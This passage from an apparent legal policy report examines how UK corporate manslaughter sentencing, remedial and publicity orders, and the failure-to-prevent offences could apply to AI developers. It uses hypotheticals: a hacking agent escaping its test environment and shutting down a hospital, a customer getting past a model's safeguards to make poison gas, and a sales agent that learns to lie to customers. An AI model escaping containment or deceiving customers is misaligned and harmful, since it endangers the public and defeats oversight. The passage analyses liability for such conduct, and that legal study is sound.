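| CAV Aerospace | Corporate manslaughter | £73 million | £600,000 | 0.8% | £310 million |
| Northern Gas Networks | Safety offence | £400 million | £5 million | 1.25% | £470 million |
| Air Products | Safety offence | $12.1 billion | £2.475 million | 0.03% | £10 million |
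| Tesco | Selling unsafe food | £50 billion | £7.5 million | 0.015% | £6 million |

The turnover figure for Air Products, from the Eastern Daily Press, is probably for the worldwide group, so the convicted company may have paid a larger share of its own turnover. The offences also differed in seriousness, but that is unlikely to fully explain why UK Athletics paid over 150 times as large a share of its turnover as Tesco did. Once a company is very large, courts seem to increase fines much more slowly than turnover.

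The Institution of Occupational Safety and Health, a professional body, wanted fines based on a percentage of turnover so that companies of different sizes would feel them more equally, HRreview reported. The previous guideline, the Sentencing Guidelines Council's *Corporate Manslaughter & Health and Safety Offences Causing Death* (2010), rejected any fixed percentage on the grounds that companies with different structures would pay very different fines for similar offences, and might reorganise themselves to pay less. The turnover bands in the current guideline are a compromise, but they don't help courts fine a company whose turnover is 750 times the threshold for the top band.

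A judge might therefore choose a round figure that the directors would notice, such as £100 million, which is about one day's revenue. The judge should normally add the money the company made through the offence. If the prosecution proved that securing the test environment would have delayed a new product by ten days, and that the product earned an extra £10 million in profit each day, this would add £100 million, for a total of £200 million. A guilty plea at the first opportunity would reduce the fine by a third, to about £133 million. These figures are invented, but an AI company racing its competitors could gain much more from a few days' lead than a builder saves by not hiring scaffolding.

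The law would allow a far larger fine. In a 2015 case about pollution by Thames Water, the Court of Appeal said that in the worst environmental cases, where a company deliberately caused great harm, a fine could reach 100 per cent of a year's pre-tax profit, even if that exceeded £100 million. In 2021 a judge fined Southern Water £90 million for thousands of illegal sewage discharges. If the same approach applied to a developer with an annual profit of £4 billion, the fine could be £4 billion. But the developer in the hospital case was careless and did not intend its agent to attack anyone, so a judge would probably impose far less. Companies have paid hundreds of millions of pounds to settle bribery cases, so a fine of that size for a corporate crime would not be unheard of.

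A developer that made a loss would ask for a lower fine, as UK Athletics did successfully. Its argument would be weaker if its losses came from choosing to spend heavily on new data centres. Judges may consider a company's finances as a whole, and a company that can raise billions from investors can afford a large fine. It could probably also pay the fine without changing how it works, so an order requiring it to change might be more useful.

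### What a remedial order can require

Sections 9 and 10 of the 2007 Act allow courts to make remedial orders and publicity orders. Only the prosecution can apply for a remedial order. It must propose the terms and first consult the enforcement authorities it considers appropriate, usually the Health and Safety Executive. The organisation can object, and the judge decides the terms.

A remedial order can require specific steps to remedy the breach, anything that resulted from the breach and helped to cause the death, or a wider weakness in the organisation's safety policies, systems or practices that the breach revealed. It must set a deadline, and can require the organisation to send the enforcement authority evidence that it has complied. Disobeying the order is a crime punishable only by another fine.

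Roper found that no court had made a remedial order by April 2021. Safety inspectors can issue notices that ban a dangerous activity or require improvements, and they normally do so long before a trial. In the Cotswold Geotechnical case, the prosecution raised the possibility of a remedial order, but the judge thought it unnecessary because the inspectors had already acted. After the UK Athletics death, a notice banned the use of both throwing cages. Sky Sports' *UK Athletics fined £350,000 for Paralympian's avoidable death* reports that the organisation tried and failed to have the ban on the second cage lifted. An organisation that has not fixed the problem by the time it is sentenced also loses significant mitigation, so organisations have a financial reason to act early.

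Roper therefore takes the lack of orders as a sign that the rest of the safety system is working. This reasoning does not apply well to an AI developer in California, because British safety inspectors may have no power over it. If no British authority had made the company change anything before the trial, a remedial order might be the only way to force it to.

### Drafting an order for a developer

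Under the guideline, judges should make a remedial order only if its terms are specific enough to enforce. An order to withdraw a named model would be specific enough if the developer ran the model on its own servers, because anyone could check whether it was still available. The developer could not obey the order if thousands of people had already downloaded the model. The order might also come too late to be useful. UK Athletics was sentenced almost nine years after the death, and a developer would probably have replaced its model many times in that period. Extending the order to "similar models" would cover the replacements, but would lead to disputes about which models count as similar.

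An order to restore a safeguard is more promising. In the hospital case, the court could forbid the company to test hacking agents on any computer with a route to the public internet, and require two engineers to check and record before each test that there is no such route. These steps are specific and would still make sense after the original agent was obsolete. In the misuse case, where a customer got help making poison gas, the court could order the company to restore a particular filter. It could not sensibly order the company to make its model impossible to misuse, because nobody knows how to do that.

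The Act seems wide enough for a court to order outside testing too, if the breach revealed poor testing. The Institution of Occupational Safety and Health wanted remedial orders to include third-party audits and compulsory training for directors. An order against an AI developer would have to name the testers or explain how to choose them, and specify their access and what the company must do if a model failed. The prosecution could ask the AI Security Institute for expert help in drafting the order. But evidence of compliance has to go to an authority that enforces health and safety law, which the AI Security Institute does not do.

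A criminal court could probably draft a good order if the experts broadly agreed on the solution, but supervising it would be harder. Section 9 lets the court extend the deadline but provides no procedure for changing the required steps, so the company might have to run a test that had since become useless. The judge would also have no official to inspect the company, and might hear nothing more about the case unless someone prosecuted the company for disobeying the order.

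### Corporate probation in North America

American federal courts can put a convicted company on probation for up to five years. The judge can require it to adopt a compliance programme, report regularly and let outside experts examine its records and question its staff. If the company breaks the conditions, the judge can make them stricter or resentence the company. This solves much of the supervision problem, because the same judge continues to oversee the company and can change the conditions as new facts emerge.

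But a judge with these powers may still fail to reform a company. A gas pipeline belonging to the Californian utility PG&E exploded in 2010 and killed eight people, and in 2017 a court put the company on five years' probation with an independent monitor. During the probation, its power lines started several wildfires, and it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over one of them. The judge added new probation conditions and questioned the company closely about how it trimmed trees near its lines. He also proposed that it inspect its whole electricity grid, but settled for less after the company estimated the cost at $75 billion or more. When the probation ended in 2022, he acknowledged that it had failed to reform the company.

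A judge supervising an AI developer would have similar trouble testing the company's claims about what was affordable or technically possible. The court could instead impose the supervision and have a regulator carry it out. The Government of Alberta's *Company sentenced for workplace fatality* (2026) describes a Canadian case in which a machine company received two years of "enhanced regulatory supervision" after an employee died in a lathe. Such an order requires the company to complete a list of improvements to its safety systems. The court also made the company pay $216,000 to a technical college, partly for a new lathe, and fined it only $1,000. Britain could copy this for AI developers, but it would first need a regulator with the staff and legal powers to supervise them.

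### Publicity orders

A publicity order can require an organisation to publicise its conviction, the details of the offence that the court specifies, the size of the fine and the terms of any remedial order. The court sets the deadline and method of publication, and disobedience is again punishable by a fine. Under the guideline, judges should ordinarily make such an order and should normally ensure that a company's shareholders learn of the conviction. They should also consider requiring a statement on the company's website, with any comment by the company kept clearly separate.

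In practice, judges have often not made publicity orders. According to Northumbria University, courts made them in only 7 of the 24 cases sentenced by April 2017. In at least three of the other cases, the offence took place before 15 February 2010, too early for an order, but excluding those three still leaves only 7 orders in 21 cases. CAV Aerospace, the largest company convicted, did not receive one, and the judge gave no reasons. The sentencing note for UK Athletics does not mention one either.

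Publicity orders have been modest. Peter Mawson Ltd, whose employee fell through a skylight, had to take out a spread in a local newspaper. Baldwins Crane Hire, whose driver died when his brakes failed, had to announce its conviction on its website and in a trade magazine. The first order, in 2013, was against a watersports club that had already stopped trading, so it could only have served as a warning to other businesses.

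Under the guideline, a newspaper notice may be unnecessary if the case is certain to be in the news anyway, and a notice costing a few thousand pounds would hardly punish a company the whole country was already discussing. Roper nevertheless favours routine publicity orders, because press reports of these cases have sometimes been wrong and an order puts an accurate account on record. This argument largely holds even for famous disasters, because years later people may remember the deaths clearly but have little idea what the company did wrong.

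In the hospital case, everyone would already know that an AI agent had shut down a hospital, so a useful order would make the developer disclose that engineers had reported an earlier escape from the same test environment, that the head of testing received the warning a month before the deaths, and that the company carried on without checking the internet connection. The court could require the developer to send this information to every business that builds products on its models, and to include it in the safety documents it publishes with new models for a few years. These readers are deciding whether to trust the company, and are more likely to act on the information than someone who sees a newspaper notice.

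They would also want to know whether the company's current models are safe, but a court could not use a publicity order to make the company disclose this. The Act limits the order to the conviction, the offence, the fine and the remedial order. If the court had ordered outside testing, the developer might have to publish that requirement but not the results. Making it publish regular test results would need other legislation.

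In the misuse case, the court should require the notice to disclose that the company's testers knew a persistent user could get round the safeguards and that the company sold the model anyway. The notice should leave out how the poisoner got round them, in case the same method still works on another model.

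## How the failure-to-prevent offences work

To convict a company of a failure-to-prevent offence, the prosecution must prove that someone acting for the company committed a crime. The company must then defend its procedures, but the prosecution does not have to prove that the company itself behaved badly. An offence of this kind would remove several of the difficulties in prosecuting a large AI developer, although under current law it still requires a crime by a person.

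### The parts of the offence

Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* contains the newest of these offences, failure to prevent fraud. The prosecution must prove that a person associated with a large organisation, such as an employee, committed one of the fraud offences listed in the Act. It must also prove that this person intended to benefit the organisation or someone they were serving on its behalf, typically a client. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves the reasonable procedures defence.

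The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), confirms that the prosecution need not show that a director or manager ordered the fraud or knew about it. Only the associated person must have been dishonest, because the company's own fault lies in its procedures. Tesco escaped conviction because its shop manager was too junior to count as the company, but that argument would not help a company charged under section 199. If a board knew nothing about what its sales staff told customers, prosecutors might even treat its ignorance as a sign that nobody was checking.

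A company can be prosecuted even if the associated person has not been charged or convicted, but without a conviction the prosecution must prove that person's crime beyond reasonable doubt at the company's trial. The official notes to the *Bribery Act 2010* describe a similar rule for bribery.

The tax offences, in sections 45 and 46 of the *Criminal Finances Act 2017*, have an extra element. A taxpayer must evade tax, a person associated with the company must criminally help, and the company must have failed to prevent that help. If an accountant makes an honest mistake that lets a client evade tax, the firm has committed no crime because the accountant has committed none.

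### The three statutes compared

The oldest failure-to-prevent offence is in section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010*. Parliament has since reused the design, changing it each time.

| | Bribery Act 2010, section 7 | Criminal Finances Act 2017, sections 45 and 46 | Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, section 199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 July 2011 | 30 September 2017 | 1 September 2025 |
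| Underlying offence | Offering, promising or giving a bribe | Criminally helping someone evade UK tax (section 45) or foreign tax (section 46) | Fraud, false accounting, fraudulent trading and other listed offences |
| Who is bound | UK companies and partnerships that carry on a business anywhere; foreign ones that carry on some business in the UK | Companies and partnerships of any size, wherever formed | Large companies and partnerships, wherever formed; small subsidiaries of large parents, for their own employees' frauds |
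| Who is associated | Anyone who performs services for the organisation; the law presumes that employees do | Employees, agents and others who perform services for it, while acting in that role | Employees, agents, subsidiaries and others who perform services for it; a subsidiary's employees, if they intend to benefit the parent |
| Intended benefit | Business, or a business advantage, for the organisation | None required | Any benefit, direct or indirect, to the organisation or to those the associate serves on its behalf |
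| Defence | "Adequate procedures" | Reasonable procedures, or that it was unreasonable to expect any | Reasonable procedures, or that it was unreasonable to expect any |
| Territorial reach | The bribery can happen entirely abroad | Section 45: conduct anywhere, if the tax is British. Section 46: the organisation is British or does business in the UK, or part of the help happens there | Part of the fraud happens in the UK, or the gain or loss does |
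| Penalty | Unlimited fine | Unlimited fine | Unlimited fine |

The fraud offence applies only to large organisations, which are those that met at least two of three conditions in the financial year before the fraud: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. A parent company's figures include its subsidiaries worldwide. The leading AI developers easily qualify. But a laboratory with £2 billion from investors, 100 employees and no product would meet only the condition on assets, so it could not commit the offence. Ministers can change or remove these thresholds without a new Act.

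A small company with a large parent can also be guilty. If a large American developer owns a thirty-person British sales company, and an employee of the sales company defrauds a customer to benefit it, prosecutors can charge the sales company. The offence covers incorporated public bodies such as NHS trusts. According to the Home Office's *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA* (2024), it does not cover police forces or government departments, both of which can commit corporate manslaughter.

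Someone outside the company is associated with it if they perform services *for or on behalf of* it. The Home Office distinguishes this from providing services *to* it, as external lawyers, accountants and engineers do. A reseller who signs up customers in a developer's name would probably be associated with the developer, while the law firm that drafted the contract would not. The associated person does not need a contract with the company. But they must be acting in their role for the company when they commit the offence, so an employee who defrauds a neighbour at the weekend does not make the employer guilty.

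The intended benefit does not have to be the fraudster's main motive, and the company does not have to receive it. An accounts department that inflates profits to attract investors has committed the underlying offence even if nobody invests. An unfair advantage over a competitor counts as a benefit. But when the fraud was meant to benefit only a client, the company is not guilty if it was a victim or intended victim.

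The wording of the defence has also changed. Read literally, "adequate procedures" would always have stopped the bribe, so a company that needed the defence could never use it. The later statutes avoid this problem by requiring only "such prevention procedures as it was reasonable in all the circumstances to expect". Under any of the three statutes, a company can have had good procedures even though an employee committed a crime. The defence depends on the procedures in place at the time of the crime, so later improvements cannot establish it.

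Foreign companies are most exposed under the Bribery Act. A French company with a branch in London could be guilty because an agent with no connection to the UK paid a bribe in Brazil. Slaughter and May contrasts this with the fraud offence, which requires a link between the fraud and the UK. That link is easy to establish when the victims are British. If an employee in California lies to customers in Manchester and they lose money, the Californian employer can be prosecuted in the UK.

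### What counts as good procedures

Each statute requires ministers to publish guidance on prevention procedures. The *Bribery Act 2010 guidance* sets out six principles, which also appear in HMRC's *Tackling tax evasion* (2017) and the Home Office's fraud guidance. The fraud guidance is the most recent and describes most fully what a company should do.

The first principle is top-level commitment. Directors should reject profit that depends on fraud, even if this means losing business, and should give prevention a realistic budget. They can delegate the work to a head of compliance, who should have direct access to the board or chief executive.

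Risk assessment means working out who could commit fraud for the company, and how. The Home Office suggests considering opportunity, motive and rationalisation (the excuses people make to themselves). A salesperson who works unsupervised has an opportunity, a large bonus provides a motive, and "everyone in this business exaggerates" is a rationalisation. Companies should also consider whether new technologies such as AI create opportunities for fraud. They typically review their assessments every two years, and a court may decide that an out-of-date assessment was not good enough.

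The procedures should be proportionate to the risk and to the company's control over the people concerned. A company can do more to supervise its own employees than a subcontractor's. Sensible measures include vetting people in sensitive jobs, changing bonuses that reward dishonesty, and stopping the same person from both requesting and approving a payment. People who did not write the prevention plan should test it. Complying with other regulations is not automatically enough, because they may not cover the fraud in question.

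Due diligence means checking people and businesses before and while they act for the company. The company may look into an agent's history and write contracts that let it dismiss an agent who breaks the rules. A company that buys another business should also check that business's record.

Communication includes training and making it safe for staff to report suspicions. The Home Office warns that a statement from the board achieves little if middle managers ignore it and encourage junior staff to get round the rules.

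Finally, under monitoring and review, the company should look for fraud, investigate what it finds and change its procedures in response. It should know in advance what would trigger an investigation and who would authorise one. If it finds the same lie in three sales calls, it should ask why all three people told it, not just discipline them.

A company that departs from the guidance can still have a defence, and following it closely does not rule out a conviction if the company overlooked a risk peculiar to its business. If a company decides to do nothing about a risk, it should record the decision and who made it. The Home Office thinks it will rarely be reasonable to have skipped the risk assessment altogether. It is unknown how strict judges and juries will be, since Trowers & Hamlins' *Early lessons from Ultra Electronics* found no reported prosecution or settlement under the fraud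 offence almost a year after it came into force.

### From a salesperson's lie to a verdict

Suppose a company with 400 employees and a turnover of £60 million sells home insulation. One of its salespeople tells a retired couple that a government grant will refund half of the £12,000 price. She knows there is no such grant. The couple sign the contract, and she earns £600 in commission.

The company counts as large because it passed the thresholds for employees and turnover the year before. The salesperson is associated with it because she is an employee doing her job. She committed fraud by false representation as soon as she told the lie, whether or not the couple bought anything. If she had misread a leaflet and honestly believed in the grant, there would be no fraud, and the company could not be guilty of failing to prevent one.

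She may have cared only about her £600. But in a similar case of a salesperson on commission, the Home Office concludes that a court can infer an intention to benefit the company, because the salesperson is paid only if the company makes a sale. The prosecution has now proved everything it needs to, and the verdict depends on the company's procedures.

The company would almost certainly be convicted if it paid its sales staff only by commission, never listened to their calls and ignored five months of complaints about grants that did not exist, even if it showed staff a training video on honesty every year.

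Suppose instead that the company sampled calls every week, had dismissed two people for lying, and phoned each customer before taking any money to ask what the salesperson had promised. The salesperson evaded this check by telling the couple that mentioning the grant would delay their refund. The company would have a good chance of acquittal, even though its procedures failed.

In a third version, the company says that supervisors regularly sampled calls, but it kept no records, and two former supervisors say that the sampling stopped months earlier. If the jurors cannot decide whom to believe, they must convict, because the company has to prove its procedures.

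The case would also be different if the sales director had told her to invent the grant. As a senior manager, he could make the company itself guilty of fraud under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that prosecutors could use section 250 to bypass the procedures defence.

### The reverse burden

In an ordinary trial, the HSE explains, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and jurors should convict only if they are sure. Most defences leave this rule intact. Green and Moody (2021), in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*, give the example of self-defence. Someone accused of assault has an evidential burden, meaning they must produce some evidence that they acted in self-defence. The prosecution must then disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt.

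A failure-to-prevent offence places a heavier, legal burden on the company, which must persuade the jury that its procedures were probably good enough. Suppose the jurors think there is a 40 per cent chance that the procedures were good enough. They must convict, whereas they would acquit if the prosecution had to disprove the defence, because 40 per cent is far more than a reasonable doubt.

The main argument for the reverse burden is that the company has the evidence. It knows what training it gave, which warnings it received and who decided to ignore them, while an investigator starts with none of this. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, summarises the idea as "the onus sits where the evidence sits". The reverse burden also gives companies a reason to keep good records, because gaps will weaken their defence.

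The objection to putting the burden of proof on the company is that a court can convict a company that may well be innocent. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, everyone charged with a crime is presumed innocent until proved guilty. British courts must interpret statutes compatibly with the Convention where they can, and have sometimes done so by reducing a defendant's legal burden to an evidential one.

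In *Lambert* (2001), a man had been convicted of possessing drugs found in his bag after failing to prove that he did not know about them. The House of Lords considered a legal burden of proof on the defendant disproportionate. According to the case summary *Restraint on Interference with Burden of Proof*, the Lords held that any interference with the presumption of innocence must be justified and go no further than necessary. But in *Johnstone* (2003), they accepted a legal burden on traders accused of trademark offences. In a passage quoted in *Don't mention rights* (2008), Lord Hope later explained that someone carrying a bag may have no idea what is in it, whereas traders can be expected to take some care over where their goods come from.

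The LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference No.4 of 2002* (2004) records two further appeals that the House of Lords decided together in 2004, with opposite results. A person found drunk in charge of a car had to prove that there was no likelihood of their driving it. A person accused of belonging to a banned terrorist organisation, who claimed to have joined before the ban and taken no part since, had only an evidential burden. The terrorism offence was so broad that it could have covered someone who had joined as a child, or in a country where the organisation was legal.

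Workplace safety law offers the closest comparison with corporate procedures. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This burden, along with the lower threshold for guilt, helps explain why safety prosecutions succeed much more often than corporate manslaughter prosecutions. In *Davies* (2002), a case brought after a reversing digger crushed a subcontractor to death, the Court of Appeal considered what the prosecution had to prove first, whether the defendant could easily prove the rest, and how serious a threat the law was meant to combat.

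The court upheld the burden because employers choose to do business in a regulated field and know what precautions they took. If the prosecution had to disprove the defence, trials would focus on what the inspectors thought the employer should have done rather than on what it did. In complicated cases, which may be the most serious, the defendant might be the only one with the relevant expertise. The court also considered that the defendant could not be imprisoned.

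A care home company and its director challenged this reasoning after a resident was fatally scalded in a bath. Their lawyers argued that safety inspectors now had ample powers to investigate, that both sides routinely called experts, and that the director could now go to prison even if the jury had a reasonable doubt. They also pointed out that prosecutors prove dangerous driving without a reverse burden. In *R v AH Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, mainly because the House of Lords had already approved *Davies* in *Chargot* (2008). The court therefore had little need to assess the new arguments.

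On these authorities, the burden of proof that the failure-to-prevent offences place on the company is probably fair. Only organisations can commit them, the penalty is a fine, and the company should know its own procedures. The statutes also treat prevention procedures as a defence separate from the offence. In the care home case, by contrast, the defendant could argue that reasonable practicability was part of the offence, which would make a reverse burden harder to justify.

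One part of the safety reasoning applies less well here. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope said that an injury shows that the employer failed to ensure safety, so it is reasonable to ask the employer for an explanation. A salesperson's lie is much weaker evidence against her employer, since even careful companies sometimes hire dishonest people. The company's advantage in access to evidence is also smaller than it first appears, because the 2023 Act gives investigators of this offence certain compulsory powers. They may be able to obtain the same emails and training records that the company would use in its defence, though these powers help less when a company never recorded what it did.

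### The contrast with corporate manslaughter

The company holds most of the evidence in both kinds of case. The prosecution has to prove every part of corporate manslaughter, so a developer may benefit from having lost its safety test logs. In a failure-to-prevent case, the company has the burden of justifying its prevention procedures, so the same loss could lead to a conviction. But the prosecution still has to prove the underlying offence, and if it needed the missing logs to do so, their loss would help the company.

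The offences also differ on causation. In a failure-to-prevent case, the prosecution does not have to prove that better precautions would have made a difference, as it would in a manslaughter case based on missing safeguards. If the insulation company had no procedures when it should have had some, it is guilty even if the salesperson would have got round any check. For AI, this would avoid some of the hardest expert evidence, about what a model would have done with a safeguard it lacked.

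The standard of fault is lower as well. A company can be convicted of failing to prevent fraud if its procedures were slightly worse than reasonable, whereas corporate manslaughter requires conduct far below what could reasonably be expected. A conviction for failing to prevent fraud therefore implies less serious wrongdoing, which makes the reverse burden easier to justify for that offence than to extend to one that blames a company for deaths.

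### When the liar is an AI agent

Suppose the insulation salesperson uses an AI agent to send 10,000 messages promising the imaginary grant. The fraud offence covers this because she is still the associated person and has still committed fraud. The agent is her tool, as a telephone would be. A company that provided such agents without considering how staff might misuse them would also have trouble proving that its procedures were reasonable, because the Home Office's advice on risk assessment mentions AI.

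The offence also covers some dishonesty about the safety of AI. The Home Office gives the example of a technical manager who falsifies pollution data to help the company avoid penalties. By the same reasoning, a developer could be guilty if an employee tried to win a contract with a British bank by claiming that a model had passed its security tests when the employee knew it had failed. If an employee of an outside testing company faked the results to benefit the developer, the testing company could be guilty, provided it was large enough.

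Suppose the insulation company replaces its sales staff with an AI agent and tells it to sell as much as possible. After thousands of conversations, the agent begins to promise a grant that does not exist, because customers then buy more often. Nobody told it to lie, and nobody at the company knows it is lying.

The company has probably not committed the offence. An "agent" in section 199 means a legal agent, typically someone with authority to make contracts for the company, and an AI system is not a legal person. Even if a court treated the system as associated with the company, there would be no underlying offence, because fraud requires dishonesty and the law does not recognise a dishonest state of mind in software. The jury would therefore never consider the company's procedures. A company that let the agent talk to customers without any checks would be safer from this charge than one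 that employed human salespeople and supervised them fairly well.

This protection may end once somebody finds out. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a statement can count as false if the person making it knows that it *might* be untrue. If a sales manager read the complaints about the grant and kept the agent running because sales were good, a prosecutor could argue that the manager was now dishonestly making those statements through the agent. The manager would then be an associated person who had committed the underlying offence. A manager who never opened the complaints would be careless, which is not enough for fraud.

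The two invented cases are further from the existing offences. In the hospital case, nobody at the developer committed fraud, bribery or a tax offence. In the misuse case, the man who made the poison gas was guilty of murder, but he was the developer's customer and did not perform services for it. If one of the developer's salespeople had told business customers that no tester could get round the model's safeguards, knowing this was false, the company might be guilty of failing to prevent that fraud. The nine deaths would not form part of the offence.

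Ministers could not solve this by adding hacking or homicide to the list of underlying offences, because the 2023 Act lets them add only offences of dishonesty, offences similar to those already listed, and certain money laundering offences. Parliament would need to pass a new statute to cover those crimes. For an AI system's own conduct to trigger liability, it would need to create a different kind of offence, such as the one Slabe proposes.

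## What failure-to-prevent cases show

British prosecutors have obtained about £2 billion from companies in cases that included a failure-to-prevent charge. Nearly all of it came from four companies, which either settled or pleaded guilty. Only one company seems to have used its prevention procedures as a defence before a jury, and the jury rejected it. Almost all the cases concern bribery. The tax offence has led to one known charge in nine years, and the fraud offence has led to none.

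### Ultra Electronics

The most recent case ended on 1 May 2026, when a judge approved a deferred prosecution agreement between the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, and Ultra Electronics Holdings, a British maker of defence and aerospace electronics. It covers three counts of failing to prevent bribery, one in Oman and two in Algeria. The main terms are a £10 million penalty, £4.8 million in costs, and yearly reports on the company's anti-bribery programme for three years, according to the SFO's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*.

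The Omani contract, for IT systems at two airports, was worth up to £200 million. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *Statement of Facts*, which Ultra agreed, staff preparing the bid discussed paying 800,000 rials (about £1.3 million) to a "third man" with the influence to win the contract. They won it in July 2011. In March 2012 a manager adapted a consultancy agreement from China, with "ZZZZ" in place of the consultant's name. The money later went into an Omani businessman's personal bank account. In Algeria, a senior executive arranged large commissions for local agents and bought an iPhone for an official who had improperly supplied tender documents.

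Ultra lost both Algerian bids, and it reported a loss of £31.8 million on the Omani contract. It was still liable, because the offence can be committed even if the bribe fails. No court has tested these facts. The SFO has charged no individuals, none has admitted wrongdoing, and some deny being involved.

Ultra reported the Algerian dealings in March 2018, after a business associate who was demanding unpaid fees called some payments "dubious" and the Algerian press began to report corruption. The SFO invited the company to negotiate in 2021. Late in the talks, in July 2022, Ultra disclosed the Omani dealings. Its own investigators had found no evidence of bribery in those dealings in 2015, but the SFO disagreed and withdrew from the talks in November 2022. By then the private equity firm Advent had bought Ultra, and the talks resumed only after Advent replaced the board and senior managers.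 The case took eight years even though the company had reported itself.

### Procedures that existed on paper

Ultra had no formal process for assessing bribery risks, but it did have several relevant policies.

| Procedure on paper | What happened |
|---|---|
| Every bid needed an authorised approval form | Investigators found no final form for the Omani bid. Staff completed the form for the Algerian airport months after the bid, and wrote that there would be no agent. |
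| Business units had to keep an up-to-date list of agents | They kept poor records, and nobody monitored the list properly. |
| Agents in high-risk countries had to pass fuller checks | An outdated scale put Algeria in the low-risk group. |
| Guidelines covered joint ventures | They lacked detail. The first version wrongly said that the Bribery Act applied only to ventures in which Ultra held a majority. |
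| Staff received anti-bribery training | Attendance records were incomplete. |

Ultra's policy treated a country as high risk if it scored 4 or less on Transparency International's corruption index, which then scored countries out of 10. Algeria scored 2.9 in 2011. The next year the index switched to scores out of 100, and Algeria got 34. Nobody at Ultra updated the threshold, so the policy wrongly counted Algeria as low risk, and agents there did not go through the fuller checks.

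Other controls failed even though people asked the right questions. In October 2011, two months after Ultra and its Omani partner registered their joint venture, the company secretary asked a divisional managing director how he knew that the partner had dealt ethically with Oman's government. He replied, "I don't!" In April 2012 the project's new director wrote that the consultant's invoice "does not sit comfortably with me" and asked to discuss it in person. A colleague approved the payment three days later.

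One check may have worked. In November 2016 the executive in charge of the Algerian bids told an agent that the agent's company had failed the legal department's checks. But the executive was trying to negotiate a lower fee at the time, so he may have said this as a bargaining tactic.

The statement of facts is a one-sided account of these procedures. Ultra's new owners wanted a settlement and had little reason to defend managers who had already left. At a trial, the defence might have found examples of the same policies stopping other bribes.

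### How a deferred prosecution agreement works

Prosecutors have been able to offer deferred prosecution agreements since 2014. They must first be satisfied that they have enough evidence and that settling is in the public interest. A judge considers the proposed terms in private and, if they are fair and the agreement is in the interests of justice, approves it in public. The prosecution formally begins but is immediately suspended. If the company complies with the terms, the prosecutor drops the case when the agreement ends. If it breaches them, the prosecutor can ask the court to revive the case and use the agreed facts against the company.

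In *The Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings Ltd*, the judge, Hilliard (2026), gave particular weight to Ultra's change of ownership and staff, which made it "effectively a different entity" from the one that had committed the offences. He also wanted to protect innocent employees and the British defence industry. Ultra had warned that it might lose government contracts if convicted, although public bodies would not have had to exclude it automatically.

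The penalty must be broadly comparable to the fine the company would have received after pleading guilty. For bribery, a court normally starts from the gross profit the company made or hoped to make. The SFO estimated this at £6.79 million for the three contracts and tripled it because Ultra's culpability was high. It then took off 45 per cent for the company's admissions and cooperation, rather than the full 50 per cent, because of the late disclosure about Oman. It took a further 10 per cent off the remainder because the offences overlapped, which left a penalty of £10,083,150.

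Under the Serious Fraud Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2026), Ultra's yearly reports will stay confidential unless both sides agree otherwise or the law requires disclosure. Even a favourable response from the SFO will not count as approval of the company's programme. The reports may help the SFO monitor Ultra, but other companies will learn very little from them.

### The earlier cases

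Sweett Group, a construction consultancy, was the first company the SFO successfully prosecuted for failing to prevent bribery. It pleaded guilty over a subsidiary's payments to win a hotel contract in Abu Dhabi, and in February 2016 a judge ordered it to pay £2.25 million. The case confirmed that a British parent could be guilty because of bribes its business abroad paid.

Rolls-Royce agreed in January 2017 to pay £497 million, plus costs, over bribery and related offences in seven countries. The company had not reported the offences itself, but the judge approved the settlement because it had since cooperated so fully. The Serious Fraud Office later closed its investigation into individuals without charging anyone.

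Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, did report itself. Its former managing director had paid £10,000 in bribes to win office contracts worth £6 million. At its trial in 2018, the firm argued that a small business in one open-plan office did not need elaborate rules, and pointed to its general policies on honesty, anti-bribery contract terms and system for approving payments. The jury convicted the firm, but by then it was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

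Airbus agreed in January 2020 to pay €991 million in Britain, as part of a €3.6 billion settlement with British, French and American authorities. The British agreement covered five counts of failing to prevent bribery in Asia and Africa. Airbus has its headquarters in France, so the case also showed that the offence can reach companies based outside Britain.

Glencore Energy UK, an oil trader, pleaded guilty in 2022 to five counts of bribery and two of failing to prevent it, all concerning oil in Africa. Spotlight on Corruption's *SFO secures £15 million bribery settlement with UK defence company Ultra Electronics* (2026) gives the penalty as a record £276 million. Prosecutors could charge the company with bribery itself because senior people had approved the payments.

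The Crown Prosecution Service can also make these agreements, and it made its first in December 2023, according to Kingsley Napley (2025). In that case the gambling company Entain agreed to pay £585 million over alleged bribery at its former Turkish business.

These settlements have rarely led to convictions of individuals. Warlow counts 13 SFO agreements in *SFO announces deferred prosecution agreement with Ultra Electronics*, while the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer counts 14. The firm found that British courts had convicted only one person over conduct covered by such an agreement.

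### Tax and fraud

In 2025 Bennett Verby, an accountancy firm in Stockport, became the first company charged with failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion. Comsure's *After 8 years, the UK is prosecuting its first FAILURE TO PREVENT* describes allegations of fraudulent claims for more than £16 million in research tax credits and Covid loans. The firm denies the charges. Six people, including a former director, face related charges. According to Simmons & Simmons' *First prosecution for failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion* (2025), none of the defendants entered a formal plea at the hearing in August 2025, and the court listed the trial for 27 September 2027, almost ten years after the offence came into force.

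By the end of 2025, the tax authority, HMRC, had 11 live investigations, was reviewing another 32 possible cases and had rejected 126 more (ICAEW, *Tax news in brief*, 2026). The number of live investigations had risen to 13 by July 2026 (White, *HMRC Investigating 13 Cos. For Failure To Prevent Tax Fraud*, 2026).

The fraud offence still seems to have produced no prosecution or settlement. It applies only to frauds committed since September 2025, so the lack of cases is not yet a sign of failure. Warlow and Clegg write in *The failure to prevent fraud offence* that the SFO wants to bring the first case. But prosecutors may sometimes prefer another charge. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) notes that where an individual's dishonesty is hard to prove, prosecutors can look for a more technical offence by a manager and attribute that to the company.

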